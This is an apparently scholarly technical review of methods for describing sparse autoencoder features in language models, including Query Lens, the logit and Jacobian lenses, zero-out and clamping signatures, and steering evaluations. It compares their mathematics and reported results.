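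Both behaviours can lower a Query Lens score. If an MLP block erases more of $v$ when it receives more of it, or an attention block writes less in the direction $v$ when $v$ is already there, the block's Jacobian maps $v$ partly to $-v$. But the Jacobian only measures responses to small changes. If a backup block stays inactive until the feature's contribution is completely gone, its Jacobian shows no response at the feature's normal activation, and the backup can only be detected by removing the feature.

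Cancellation also happens when nothing has been removed from the model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the stream with what the next layer adds, over about 100,000 tokens. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries, the size of the stream in Llama 3.1 8B, would almost never have a similarity below −0.1. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. The opposition between neighbouring layers was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model and absent early in training.

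To test whether the next layer was reacting to the previous one, they scaled the previous layer's contribution from zero to double its normal size. The next layer opposed larger contributions more strongly, and the similarity changed roughly linearly. This is reassuring for a method based on derivatives, because it suggests that the next layer responds gradually rather than abruptly. Beyond double the normal size, however, the next layer's ability to cancel the contribution began to weaken. Patrawala and colleagues cite earlier work in which effective steering needed up to ten times a feature's highest observed activation. At that strength, the next layer may fail to suppress tokens it normally suppresses, and the Query Lens score would underestimate them.

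Patrawala and colleagues calculated the next layer's Jacobian in 50 cases with cancellation. For each of the 50 directions in which the previous layer had written most, they measured how much of the next layer's response lay along that same direction. A value of −1 means that the layer removes exactly as much as it receives. The values clustered around −1 and 0.5, so the layer erased some directions completely and reinforced others. In 50 cases without cancellation, the values clustered around 0.

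The measure excludes any response in other directions, so a feature with a value of −1 can still have an effect. In the two-coordinate example, it counts the block's removal of 80% of $v$ but not the 1.5 that the block writes for token B. A layer that seems to erase a feature may be converting it into a direction that later layers or the unembedding can use. Query Lens includes the response both along the feature's direction and in other directions. If the layer erases the feature and writes nothing in other directions, the feature's total effect is zero, but the logit lens still lists 25 tokens for it.

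To explain this, Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer, which can use more context, removes the wrong ones. For instance, at the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two. They did not test this hypothesis. If it is right, the same feature would survive in some texts and disappear in others, and a single signature would mix the two cases.

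GPT-2 is one of the two families that showed no cancellation between neighbouring layers, so such cancellation can't explain feature 4209. Cancellation could still occur across layers further apart, as in the Chinchilla model. Cancellation between neighbouring layers is more likely to matter for the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models that Lee and colleagues also studied, since earlier generations of both families show it.

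### Computing the score

Adding up 4.2 million paths one at a time would be impractical, but the calculation never has to separate them. Lee and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on 1,024 passages of 32 tokens each from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and use the resulting hidden states as the points at which to take the derivatives.
2. Start with $u = v$.
3. For each later block in order, replace $u$ with $u + Ju$.
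4. After the last block, multiply $u$ by $U^\top$ to get one score per token.
5. Combine the results from the sampled text and keep the 25 highest-scoring tokens.

After one later layer, $u$ contains the sum of all four paths through that layer, and each further update doubles the number of paths included. Carrying feature 4209 through the later layers takes 22 updates.

The product $Ju$ is a Jacobian-vector product, which standard machine learning software can compute without constructing $J$. Constructing $J$ for GPT-2 Small would take 768 passes through the later layers, one for each entry of the stream. Computing the product takes one pass and requires storing only one vector.

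Carrying a single feature through the later layers takes one pass per context, far fewer than the 768 needed to compute a matrix that works for every feature. But the SAE has about 32,000 features per layer, so for a whole dictionary, computing the matrix takes fewer passes. The Jacobian lens makes use of this by averaging such matrices over many contexts.

Lee and colleagues do not fully specify how they combine results from different contexts. In an appendix on how much the results vary between contexts, they treat the final vectors $u$ from individual tokens as samples and calculate their mean, so a plain average seems most likely. Multiplication by the unembedding is linear, so averaging the vectors gives the same result as averaging the token scores. A plain average gives more weight to contexts in which the later blocks respond strongly. Averaging each token's rank instead would weight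 all contexts equally and could produce a different list.

The paper also doesn't say that the feature has to be active in the sampled text. The same sample of 32,768 tokens serves every feature, so a feature that is active on one token in a thousand would be active on about 33 of them. The derivative still exists at the other tokens, where the activation is zero, but there it describes what would happen if a little of $v$ were added in unrelated text. Using one sample avoids searching for passages that activate each feature, but it may be less accurate. For example, the later neurons that would respond to an Arabic script feature in Arabic text may be off in English text, where their $f'$ is close to zero. An average dominated by English would then miss most of their effect.

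It is also unclear whether the score includes a feature's effects on later positions. Attention lets a feature at one token influence the stream at every token after it, so a complete derivative would need a separate matrix for each pair of positions. Lee and colleagues write each Jacobian as a single square matrix with as many rows as the stream has entries, which relates a position only to itself. If this notation is literal, their score covers only the prediction made at the feature's own token and would miss much of what some features do. For example, a feature at the name "Wagner" that represents baseball might have little effect on the next word and matter only at the end of the prompt, when an attention block retrieves it.

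Lee and colleagues checked whether the choice of sample changes the signatures. They drew three independent samples from the Pile, calculated value signatures for GPT-2 Small from each, and divided the number of tokens that appeared on all three lists by the number that appeared on at least one. The average was 0.89, which means the three lists typically shared about 23 or 24 of their 25 tokens. An SAE with four times as many features gave almost the same figure.

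They conclude that a signature is a property of the feature and not of the text used to compute it. The test shows only that 32,768 tokens are enough for a stable average over the Pile, because all three samples come from the same mixture of text and the feature is probably inactive in most of each one. Comparing this signature with one computed only from texts that activate the feature would show whether the list stays the same in those texts.

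## What switches a feature on, as opposed to what it promotes

The Query Lens score starts from a feature's decoder vector, so it describes only what the feature does once it is on. The encoder vector determines what turns it on, and a feature can respond to some tokens while promoting others. Lee and colleagues give input-side and output-side signatures for feature 22419 at layer 5 of Gemma-3-270M, a small Google model. The input list includes "Francisco", "SF", "Fremont" and "Sonoma". The output list includes "Vancouver", "Seattle", "Beijing" and "Chinatown", and the only name on both is "SF". If both lists are right, the feature detects San Francisco and mostly promotes other cities, so someone who saw only the output list would probably guess the wrong trigger.

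### How often one feature has both roles

Arad and colleagues measured the two roles separately in Gemma-2 2B and 9B. They sampled 100 SAE features from every layer, for a total of 2,600 in the smaller model and 4,200 in the larger. For each feature, they took the top 20 logit lens tokens of its decoder vector and compared them with the inputs that activate it and with its effect on the output.

For the input score, they took 20 to 100 sentences that activate the feature, noted the token with the strongest activation in each, and calculated what share of those tokens was on the list. For the output score, they ran the model on the prompt "In my experience," and turned the feature up by ten times the activation of the strongest feature present. They took the listed token that the model now ranked highest and computed

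$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The output score is this number minus the same quantity without the intervention. The first factor is close to 1 for any token near the top of the ranking, so the score is roughly the probability that the intervention gives to a token on the list. (Lee and colleagues use the same two names for their own measures.)

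Most features had an input score near zero, an output score near zero, or both. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. In between, both scores were low.

Feature 9508 at layer 8 has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. It fires on the word "primary", and its top logit lens tokens are all spellings of that word. Turning it up moderately had no visible effect, but turning it up a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Feature 8827 at layer 22, whose top tokens are spellings of "hair", has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Turning it up by a suitable amount made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

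The "primary" feature clearly affected the output, but its output score is near zero because the tokens it promoted were not on its logit lens list. Later layers apparently turned "primary" into "school", an indirect effect that the logit lens doesn't capture. So part of the shift from input roles to output roles in deeper layers may come from the logit lens missing the indirect effects of early features. Arad and colleagues respond to a related concern, that the lens is uninterpretable in early layers, by noting that many features have high input scores as early as layers 0 and 1. This shows that the lists match what triggers those features, but it doesn't show that they match what the features promote.

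A few features had both high input scores and high output scores, and steering with them had a similar result. For feature 6820 at layer 18, the top token is "contact", but the steered text kept repeating "lenses", which is further down the list. Arad and colleagues checked this with pointwise mutual information, which is positive when two tokens occur together more often than chance. Features with high input scores tended to produce words that commonly accompany their top token, whatever their output score. These features may be a poor choice for steering, since they promote what usually follows a concept more than the concept itself.

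### Choosing features to steer with

People who want to steer a model towards a concept usually pick a feature that fires on text about it. Arad and colleagues tested whether the output score is a better guide. For each feature, they generated 20-token continuations of 50 neutral openings and counted how many tokens from the feature's list appeared. Texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 of these tokens when all features were included, and 1.1 to 1.4 when only features scoring above 0.9 were kept. Dropping the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Part of the gain came from depth, because features in the later layers averaged about 0.8 without any filtering, but the filter raised that figure too.

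This test counts the same logit lens tokens that define the output score, so some improvement was to be expected. A stronger test used AxBench, Wu and colleagues' 2025 benchmark of steering methods. It covers 1,000 pairs of a concept and an SAE feature from layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. A language model, here Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gives each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it includes the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a text that fails on one scores badly.

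| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE steering, as Wu and colleagues reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE steering, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE steering, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, a method that learns from labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues claim a two- to threefold improvement relative to the first row. Their rerun is the fairer comparison because it used the same instructions and judge as the filtered version. Against the rerun, the filter improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filtered averages also seem to cover only the concepts whose features passed, while the figures for ReFT-r1 and prompting cover all concepts. Even so, the filter helped at both layers, on ratings that don't depend on the logit lens, so a feature's triggers are a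 poor basis for choosing what to steer with.

### Why the decoder vector is the wrong place to look for triggers

Arad and colleagues could find triggers on a decoder vector's list partly because of Gemma-2's architecture. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) computed two token lists for each feature, one from the decoder vector and the unembedding and the other from the encoder vector and the embedding. They counted a list as coherent if its top tokens were similar in spelling and in embedding and a few tokens dominated the scores.

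In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no decoder lists were coherent in the first layers, but more than half were in the last. Many encoder lists were coherent in the first layers, but hardly any were after the first third of the model. In Gemma-2, both kinds of list were most often coherent near the two ends of the model. Liu and Deng attribute the difference between the models to Gemma-2's use of one matrix for embedding and unembedding, and to the close alignment between encoder and decoder vectors in its SAEs. In a model like Llama, Arad and colleagues' input score would probably be low in the early layers even for features that recognise particular tokens.

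The encoder vector is therefore the better starting point for finding what switches a feature on. But in Llama, coherent encoder lists disappear after the first third of the layers. This may be because later features no longer respond to particular tokens, or because earlier blocks have changed a token's representation so much that comparing the encoder vector with raw embeddings no longer works.

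### Carrying the encoder vector back to the embedding

Query Lens deals with the second possibility by including those blocks. Let $z = \langle h, k\rangle$ be the inner product of the stream with the feature's encoder vector $k$, before the SAE's nonlinearity. A small change $\delta$ in the current token's embedding passes through every block up to the feature's layer $l$, and each block multiplies it by the identity plus its Jacobian, as on the output side. The resulting change in $z$ is $g^\top\delta$, with

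$$g^\top = k^\top \prod_{m \le l}\big(I + J^m_M\big)\big(I + J^m_A\big)$$

The vector $g$ is the direction in which a change to the embedding raises $z$ fastest. To compute it, one starts with $g = k$ and works backward from the feature's layer to the first, replacing $g$ with $g + J^\top g$ at each block. This takes a single backward pass, the same operation that computes gradients in training. For a transcoder, which reads the stream just before its layer's MLP block, the calculation skips that block.

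The transpose swaps the roles of keys and values. For an MLP block whose neurons have keys $k_j$ and values $w_j$,

$$J_M^\top g = \sum_j f'\big(\langle h, k_j\rangle\big)\,\langle w_j, g\rangle\, k_j$$

On the input side, a neuron whose value matches the feature contributes its key to $g$, whereas on the output side a neuron whose key matches the feature contributes its value. For example, if an early neuron fires on "bank" and writes a direction that a later feature detects, the neuron's key becomes part of $g$.

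### Ranking tokens by substitution

The remaining step is to turn $g$ into a list of tokens. An embedding can't move freely in the direction $g$, because only the embeddings of actual tokens can occur as input. Lee and colleagues therefore ask which token, put in place of the current one, would move the embedding most nearly in that direction. If the current token $x$ has embedding $e_x$, replacing it with token $t$ shifts the input by $e_t - e_x$. The score of $t$ is

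$$s_t = g^\top\, \frac{e_t - e_x}{\|e_t - e_x\|}$$

These shifts, each scaled to length one, are the columns of what Lee and colleagues call the centred and normalised embedding matrix. Dividing by the length can change how tokens rank in a given context, whereas centring alone can't, because it subtracts the same number, $g^\top e_x$, from every token's score. Suppose $g = (1, 0)$, and one substitution shifts the embedding by $(3, 4)$ and another by $(2, 0)$. The first raises $z$ by 3 and the second by 2, but most of the first shift is in an irrelevant direction. After normalisation, the scores are 0.6 and 1, so the second token ranks higher. Without normalisation, tokens with embeddings far from all the others could fill the list because replacing anything with them is a large change.

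The approximation is rougher here than on the output side, because swapping one word for another is a large change. A neuron that would respond to "bank" may be off while the current token is "the", in which case it contributes nothing to $g$. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that $g$ may not match any substitution exactly. Even so, the lists are nearly as stable across text samples as output signatures, with an average overlap of 0.85 for GPT-2 Small.

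### Why the derivative stops before the nonlinearity

The method differentiates $z$ rather than the feature's actual activation, $a = f(z)$, because the derivative of $a$ is exactly zero when the feature is off. The SAEs in these tests use either Top-K or JumpReLU, which sets $z$ to zero below a threshold and leaves it unchanged above, so a small change in the input leaves an inactive feature off. Most features are off at most of the sampled tokens, and those tokens would contribute nothing to a derivative of $a$. The derivative of $z$ still shows which substitutions would bring an inactive feature closer to turning on, and it equals the derivative of $a$ where the feature is already on.

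Lee and colleagues compare this to the straight-through estimator, a training technique that applies a step-like function in the forward pass and treats it as the identity in the backward pass. They argue that raising $z$ is exactly what it takes to raise $a$, because the nonlinearity only acts as a gate. That holds for JumpReLU once $z$ passes the threshold. In a Top-K SAE, a feature must also have one of the $K$ highest scores. A substitution that raises $z$ will still leave the feature off if it raises the scores of $K$ other features above it, and the input signature doesn't account for this.

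### Two readings

Feature 35333 at layer 17 of Gemma-3-1B has 36 attention and MLP blocks between it and the embedding. Multiplying its encoder vector directly by the embedding matrix gives "ónica", "irchen", "itemconfig", "mellitus", "hbox" and word fragments in several scripts. The Query Lens list has "bank" in many spellings, along with "banking", "banker" and the words for a bank in Chinese, Korean and Hindi. GPT-5-nano rated the first list 1 out of 10 for coherence and the second 10. The translations also help show which kind of bank the feature responds to, since the Chinese word means a financial institution and not a riverbank.

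Feature 29376 in GPT-2 Small is at layer 11, the last, so the whole model lies between it and the embedding. The direct method's list begins with "stuff", "grain", "issance" and "banks". The Query Lens list contains "food", "grocery", "supermarket" and "culinary", but also "famine", "starving" and "SNAP", the name of the American food aid programme. The direct list was again rated 1 and the Query Lens list 10. This feature seems to respond to a subject, whereas the bank feature responds to a single word and its translations.

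Lee and colleagues also print passages that activate a few other features. A layer 7 feature in Gemma-3-1B with "measles", "pox" and "polio" on its list activates in a sentence about reported measles cases and another about polio in India. These are selected examples, and other lists contain more unrelated tokens. About ten of the 25 tokens on the San Francisco list, such as "Fidel", "Foley" and "FP", share little with the city except the letter F.

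### Triggers longer than one token

An input signature is computed by substituting one token at a time at the position where the feature would fire, leaving the earlier words unchanged, and combining the results from thousands of unrelated contexts. A feature that fires on "bank" only in a story about a robbery could therefore get the same list as one that fires on every "bank". The feature that Bloom and Lin found firing on punctuation after "he" or "his" would at best get a list of punctuation marks. If a feature detects a situation, such as a speaker changing their mind, there may be no token that turns it on in an average context, but the method will still return 25 tokens. Lee and colleagues test their lists against single activating tokens, so their results don't show how well the method works for longer triggers.

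Such features may be common. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined features that rank highly as candidates for representing reasoning, and measured how concentrated each feature's activations were on a small set of tokens. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of them scored above 0.5 on this measure. The rest spread their activations more widely, and a short list of tokens would probably describe them badly. Candidate reasoning features are an unusual group, so these shares may not hold for a whole dictionary. For the same model and layer, concentration was also generally lower on one of the two datasets than on the other, so a feature that looks tied to a few words in one collection of text may have a broader trigger in another.

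## Measuring the effect by removing or clamping a feature

Query Lens uses a derivative to predict how a feature changes the logits. One can also measure the change by running the model twice with different activations for the feature and subtracting one set of logits from the other. The difference is a total effect, like the Query Lens score, but for a finite change in the feature's activation.

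Let $a_{\text{clean}}$ be the feature's activation in a normal run, and let $y(a)$ be the logits after someone sets the activation to $a$. Zero-out removes the feature:

$$s_{\text{ZO}} = y(a_{\text{clean}}) - y(0)$$

TokenChange clamps the feature, which means holding its activation at a chosen value, usually a high one:

$$s_{\text{TC}} = y(a_{\text{clamp}}) - y(a_{\text{clean}})$$

Averaging the scores over sampled text and keeping the top tokens gives a signature. Lee and colleagues computed signatures for both removal and clamping on the same 32,768 tokens they used for Query Lens, with clamps of 1, 5 and 10.

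Zero-out works only on text where the feature is on. Where it is off, the two runs are identical and every score is zero, so the whole list for a rare feature comes from a small part of the sample. TokenChange turns the feature on everywhere, so it can produce a list even for a feature that never fires in the sample. Its drawback is that most of its measurements come from text where the feature would normally be off.

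### Tangent and secant

On a plot of a token's logit against the feature's activation, the Query Lens score is the slope of the tangent at $a_{\text{clean}}$. Zero-out and TokenChange measure how much the logit rises between two points on the curve. Dividing that rise by the distance between the two activations gives the slope of the secant, the straight line through both points. Within one text, this division scales every token's score by the same factor, so it does not change the ranking.

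The two kinds of measurement are related by

$$y(a_2) - y(a_1) = \int_{a_1}^{a_2} \frac{\partial y}{\partial a}\, da$$

A measured difference adds up the slopes over the whole interval, while Query Lens uses the slope at a single point. The two methods give the same ranking if the curves are straight lines, but a neuron that switches on partway through the interval bends the curves, so the rankings can differ.

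For example, suppose a later neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(a - 2)$. At $a = 1$ the neuron is off and a slightly higher activation leaves it off, so the slope is 0. Clamping the feature to 5 nevertheless raises the neuron's output from 0 to 3. Now let the neuron's output go to the logit of token B, and let the feature itself add $0.5a$ to the logit of token A. The scores depend on the measurement and on where the feature starts:

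| Measurement | A, from $a=1$ | B, from $a=1$ | A, from $a=3$ | B, from $a=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query Lens | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Zero-out | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| TokenChange, clamp of 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Starting from $a = 1$, only TokenChange gives B a score above zero. Starting from $a = 3$, Query Lens and TokenChange both rank B first, but zero-out ranks A first because the neuron has no effect when the activation is below 2.

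All of these numbers are correct, and the choice between them depends on the purpose. Zeroing out a feature measures what it contributed to a particular prediction, and also captures backup behaviour, which a derivative can miss. Clamping the feature to 5 measures the effect of steering with an activation of 5. The slope is better for small adjustments, or for a description that doesn't depend on a chosen strength.

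### Clamps outside the normal range

Zero is an ordinary value for an SAE feature, but clamping a feature to a high value can produce activations that the model never produces by itself. Each later block normalises the stream before using it, so if the stream is $r + av$ and $a$ is very large, the block's input is almost the same as it would be for $v$ alone. The information about the text, which is in $r$, then has little effect. Every later block responds to a nearly constant vector unlike anything in training, and the resulting token list may have little to do with the feature's normal role.

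No single clamp value suits every feature, because an activation of 5 may be routine for one and far above the maximum for another. For their steering test in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) therefore chose clamp values that shifted the next-token probabilities by a set KL divergence from the unmodified model, either 0.25 or 0.5. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. They also tried targets of 0.5 and 1 on 800 features from Gemma-2 2B. The results were similar, but more of the text was degenerate, so they kept the lower targets.

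Lee and colleagues used the same lower targets to choose steering strengths for their output score, but their TokenChange signatures used the fixed clamps. The best clamp differed across models, so TokenChange requires tuning a setting that Query Lens doesn't have.

### Descriptions written from the lists

Gur-Arieh and colleagues wanted to know whether output tokens could replace activating texts as the basis for a description. They compared three methods, each of which gives evidence to GPT-4o mini and has it write the description:

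- MaxAct, the usual procedure, supplies the texts that activate the feature most.
- VocabProj supplies the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens from the logit lens, with the final normalisation applied.
- TokenChange supplies the 20 tokens at each end of the list after clamping, averaged over 32 passages of 32 tokens.

The tests covered descriptions of about 12,000 SAE features and MLP neurons from four models. For the input-based test, Gemini 1.5 Pro used each description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the feature's peak activation was higher on average in the first five. If the feature stayed off in all ten, the description failed, so pass rates can be far below 50%.

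For the output-based test, they steered the model with the feature and collected 12 short continuations of neutral openings such as "I think". They did the same with two random features, then asked GPT-4o mini which of the three sets matched the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Half of the clamps set the feature to a negative value, which these SAE features never take, so part of the test measures the effect of reversing the feature's direction.

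MaxAct won the input-based test clearly. It passed for 56% of SAE features from the MLP blocks of Llama-3.1 8B, against 20% for VocabProj and 25% for TokenChange. On the output-based test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that the other two methods usually did better. Pass rates for three sets of SAE features show that the advantage was uneven:

| SAE features | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange |
|---|---|---|---|
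| Gemma-2 2B, residual stream | 49.2% | 56.5% | 54.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, MLP | 49.6% | 48.2% | 53.1% |
| GPT-2 Small, residual stream | 44.1% | 42.8% | 43.4% |

The margins of error are between two and three points, so the methods are indistinguishable for GPT-2.

VocabProj and TokenChange also scored about the same for Gemma-2, although VocabProj measures only the direct effect and TokenChange measures the total effect. This is some evidence against the need to measure indirect effects, but the test is coarse. A description only has to fit one set of texts better than two unrelated sets. The rates are also averaged over all layers, which obscures VocabProj's worse performance in the early layers, where indirect effects should matter most.

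Combining the methods helped on both tests. For Gemma-2, the combinations beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points. Giving the explainer all the raw evidence at once generally worked better for inputs, and joining the finished descriptions end to end worked best for outputs. Some of this gain may arise because a description with two guesses can pass if either is right. But the input and output descriptions can also be related. For example, one feature fires on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war, which makes sense for a feature that produces phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

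Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma-2 features. The two were similar for 41 features. For 23, they covered different but complementary aspects, and for another 23 the VocabProj description was a more general version of the MaxAct one. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. All of these descriptions had passed both tests, so the share of unrelated pairs is probably higher among features in general.

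Output tokens also helped find inputs that activate features with no known activating texts. In some Gemma-2 SAEs, up to 29% of the features had never fired in Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features and their activating texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such "dead" features and built prompts from their VocabProj and TokenChange tokens. Of the residual stream features, 62% fired on at least one prompt, compared with only 9% of those from MLP blocks. Most of the successful prompts were the marker that opens a text followed by a single token. Some "dead" features can therefore fire, but a lone token is an unusual input, and the result doesn't show that they do anything in ordinary text.

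### The cost of a run for every feature

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimated the computation needed to describe every MLP feature in Gemma-2 2B. MaxAct took $3.9 \times 10^{16}$ arithmetic operations on a sample of 25,000 passages of 128 tokens. VocabProj took $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ and TokenChange took $9.9 \times 10^{13}$, so TokenChange would need about 1/400 as much computation as MaxAct.

The TokenChange figure seems too low. MaxAct's total works out to about $1.2 \times 10^{10}$ operations per token, and at that rate the TokenChange budget covers about 8,000 tokens. Each clamped run covers 1,024 tokens and measures one feature, so the budget is enough for about eight features.

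MaxAct records every feature's activation in the same pass over the text, whereas TokenChange needs a new run for each feature. By this count, TokenChange takes more computation than MaxAct above about 3,100 features, and the smallest Gemma-2 SAEs in the study have about 16,000 per layer. Starting each run at the feature's own layer would save roughly half of TokenChange's computation on average. MaxAct's computation also grows with the amount of text, so TokenChange could still require less when features are so rare that finding examples takes a far larger sample. Query Lens has the same scaling problem as TokenChange, but VocabProj does not, because it never runs the model.

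### How many tokens one feature affects

A list of 25 tokens describes a feature's effect well only if the effect is concentrated on a few tokens. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) measured how concentrated the effects are for SAEs at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. The Query Lens tests use their GPT-2 SAEs.

They removed the features at a token one at a time and recorded how every logit changed, at that position and later ones, for 16 positions in all. At each position they subtracted the median change, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were. They joined the results into one long vector $x$ with $n$ entries and computed

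$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\|x\|_1}{\|x\|_2}\right)^2$$

where $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\|x\|_2$ is the vector's length. If $m$ entries change by the same amount and the rest stay at zero, the result is $m/n$, so it acts as the share of entries affected. For normally distributed changes, it is about $2/\pi$, or 64%.

Removing an SAE feature affected between 10% and 14% of GPT-2's vocabulary, or 5,000 to 7,000 tokens, at each position. Removing a single entry of the residual stream, which is what one would do without an SAE, affected 60%, close to the figure for random changes. SAE features therefore have much more focused effects, though not narrow ones. Many of the changes may be small, but a signature still leaves out most of the tokens that a feature affects.

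Increasing $K$, the number of features that a Top-K SAE keeps active, also made effects more concentrated, until the trend reversed at $K = 512$. At that point $K$ was close to the stream's 768 entries, and many features were active much of the time. Below 512 there was a trade-off, because a larger $K$ also made it harder to explain a feature by the token patterns that trigger it.

### Removing features that stand for one token

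Removal tests are clearest for features that represent a single word, because we know in advance which logit to watch. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) screened 3.9 million features from six models to find such features. The SAEs came from three families, each with its own training recipe: GemmaScope (grouped with an older GPT-2 set), LlamaScope and BatchTopK, a community set.

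The removal tests used features whose decoder vector pointed clearly towards one token's embedding. The models ran on 4,096 passages of 128 tokens, with $a v$ subtracted from the stream wherever the feature was on, and the tests measured the change in that token's logit. Other features from the same SAE with similar activation strength served as controls. Across seven combinations of model and SAE family, removing single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than removing controls at 178 of 208 layers. Most of the exceptions were in Gemma-3-1B, where 27 of 51 layers showed this difference.

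Some of this follows from how Cho and colleagues chose the features. Because Gemma-2 embeds and unembeds tokens with the same matrix, a decoder vector that points towards a token's embedding directly raises that token's logit, and removing it lowers the logit. To account for this, they compared the features with controls that were equally aligned with an embedding. The difference remained significant in eight of nine cases, so alignment alone doesn't explain it.

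A statistically significant effect can still be tiny. Removing a GemmaScope feature in Gemma-2-2B lowered the logit of the feature's token by an average of 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. These drops make the token about 2% and 23% less likely, respectively, relative to a token whose logit stays the same. The type of word also mattered, with an average drop of 0.52 for numbers and 0.06 for ordinary nouns.

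The test follows only the token that a feature stands for, so features in early layers can have substantial effects despite their small numbers. When Arad and colleagues steered with the "primary" feature, it mainly promoted "school", which this test would have missed. Cho and colleagues also applied the logit lens at every layer after the removal, and found that removing early features caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption across those layers as removing late ones. Much of that gap could arise because early features have more layers left to disrupt. In a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has about 22 layers after it, and one in the last quarter has two or three.

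The results also differed by SAE family. Cho and colleagues checked the token's logit lens rank at the feature's own layer, immediately after the removal. With LlamaScope, 96% to 98% of features left the token within twice its previous rank, compared with 62% to 71% for GemmaScope on the two Gemma-2 models. In these cases the rest of the stream must already favour the token almost as strongly. This is different from the backup behaviour that McGrath and colleagues found, because no later block has acted at that point. But LlamaScope was tested only on Llama-based models and GemmaScope only on Gemma models, so the difference may come from the models and not the SAEs. In either case, a correctly described feature can have a zero-out score near zero because other features carry the same information.

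## The Jacobian lens: one averaged map for every feature

The Jacobian lens uses one matrix per layer for all the features in that layer, whereas Query Lens and clamping need a separate calculation for each feature. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and used it to argue that language models have something like the "global workspace" that one theory of consciousness attributes to the brain. The method does not depend on that claim.

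### Averaging over contexts and positions

Because attention carries changes to later positions, each pair of positions has its own Jacobian. Let $J_c^{t\to t'}$ be the one from the stream after layer $l$ at position $t$ to the final stream at position $t'$, in passage $c$. The lens averages these matrices over all passages and over all pairs in which $t'$ is the same as $t$ or later:

$$\bar J_l = \mathbb{E}_{c,\;t\le t'}\big[J_c^{t\to t'}\big]$$

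Gurnee and colleagues computed the average Jacobian $\bar J_l$ over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to a model's training data. Most of their results are for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. To read a stream vector $h$, they multiply it by $\bar J_l$, then apply the final normalisation and the unembedding. Replacing $\bar J_l$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

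The averaging is meant to separate two effects that a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes. A direction that represents "spider" may make the model more likely to say "spider" in many contexts. In a question about how many legs the animal has, it also makes "eight" more likely. Averaging over unrelated text dilutes the question-specific effect and keeps the general one.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, gives an example from Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layers 22 to 24, after which words such as "legs" and "claws" ranked higher. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26.

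Gurnee and colleagues ran a larger test with six sets of prompts. In each prompt, the model had to work out a word that was neither in the prompt nor the next token. The Jacobian lens ranked these unspoken words higher than the logit lens and the tuned lens did on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. On the multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the unspoken word changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's direction. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, which the averaging was not meant to improve.

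### The same score as an averaged Query Lens

To get a signature for an SAE feature, one applies the matrix to its decoder vector and ranks the tokens by

$$s = U^\top \bar J_l\, v$$

This is arguably a better use of the matrix than reading whole stream vectors, because a Jacobian describes the effect of a small change. A weakly active feature adds a small multiple of $v$, whereas a full stream vector is not a small change.

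The score is closely related to Query Lens. Let $J_c$ be the Jacobian from layer $l$ to the end of the model in context $c$, which Query Lens builds up block by block. The Query Lens score in that context is $U^\top J_c v$. Its average over $N$ contexts is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c} U^\top J_c\, v \;=\; U^\top\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c} J_c\right) v \;=\; U^\top \bar J\, v$$

Neither $U$ nor $v$ depends on the context, so both can move outside the sum. If Lee and colleagues take a plain average, as seems likely, the two methods compute the same quantity and can differ only in their settings. The equality would fail if Lee and colleagues instead averaged each token's rank or took the median score.

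| Setting | Query Lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|
| Positions affected | Apparently only the feature's own | The feature's own and all later ones |
| Text | 1,024 passages of 32 tokens | 1,000 passages of 128 tokens |
| Last layer | Included | Left out by default |
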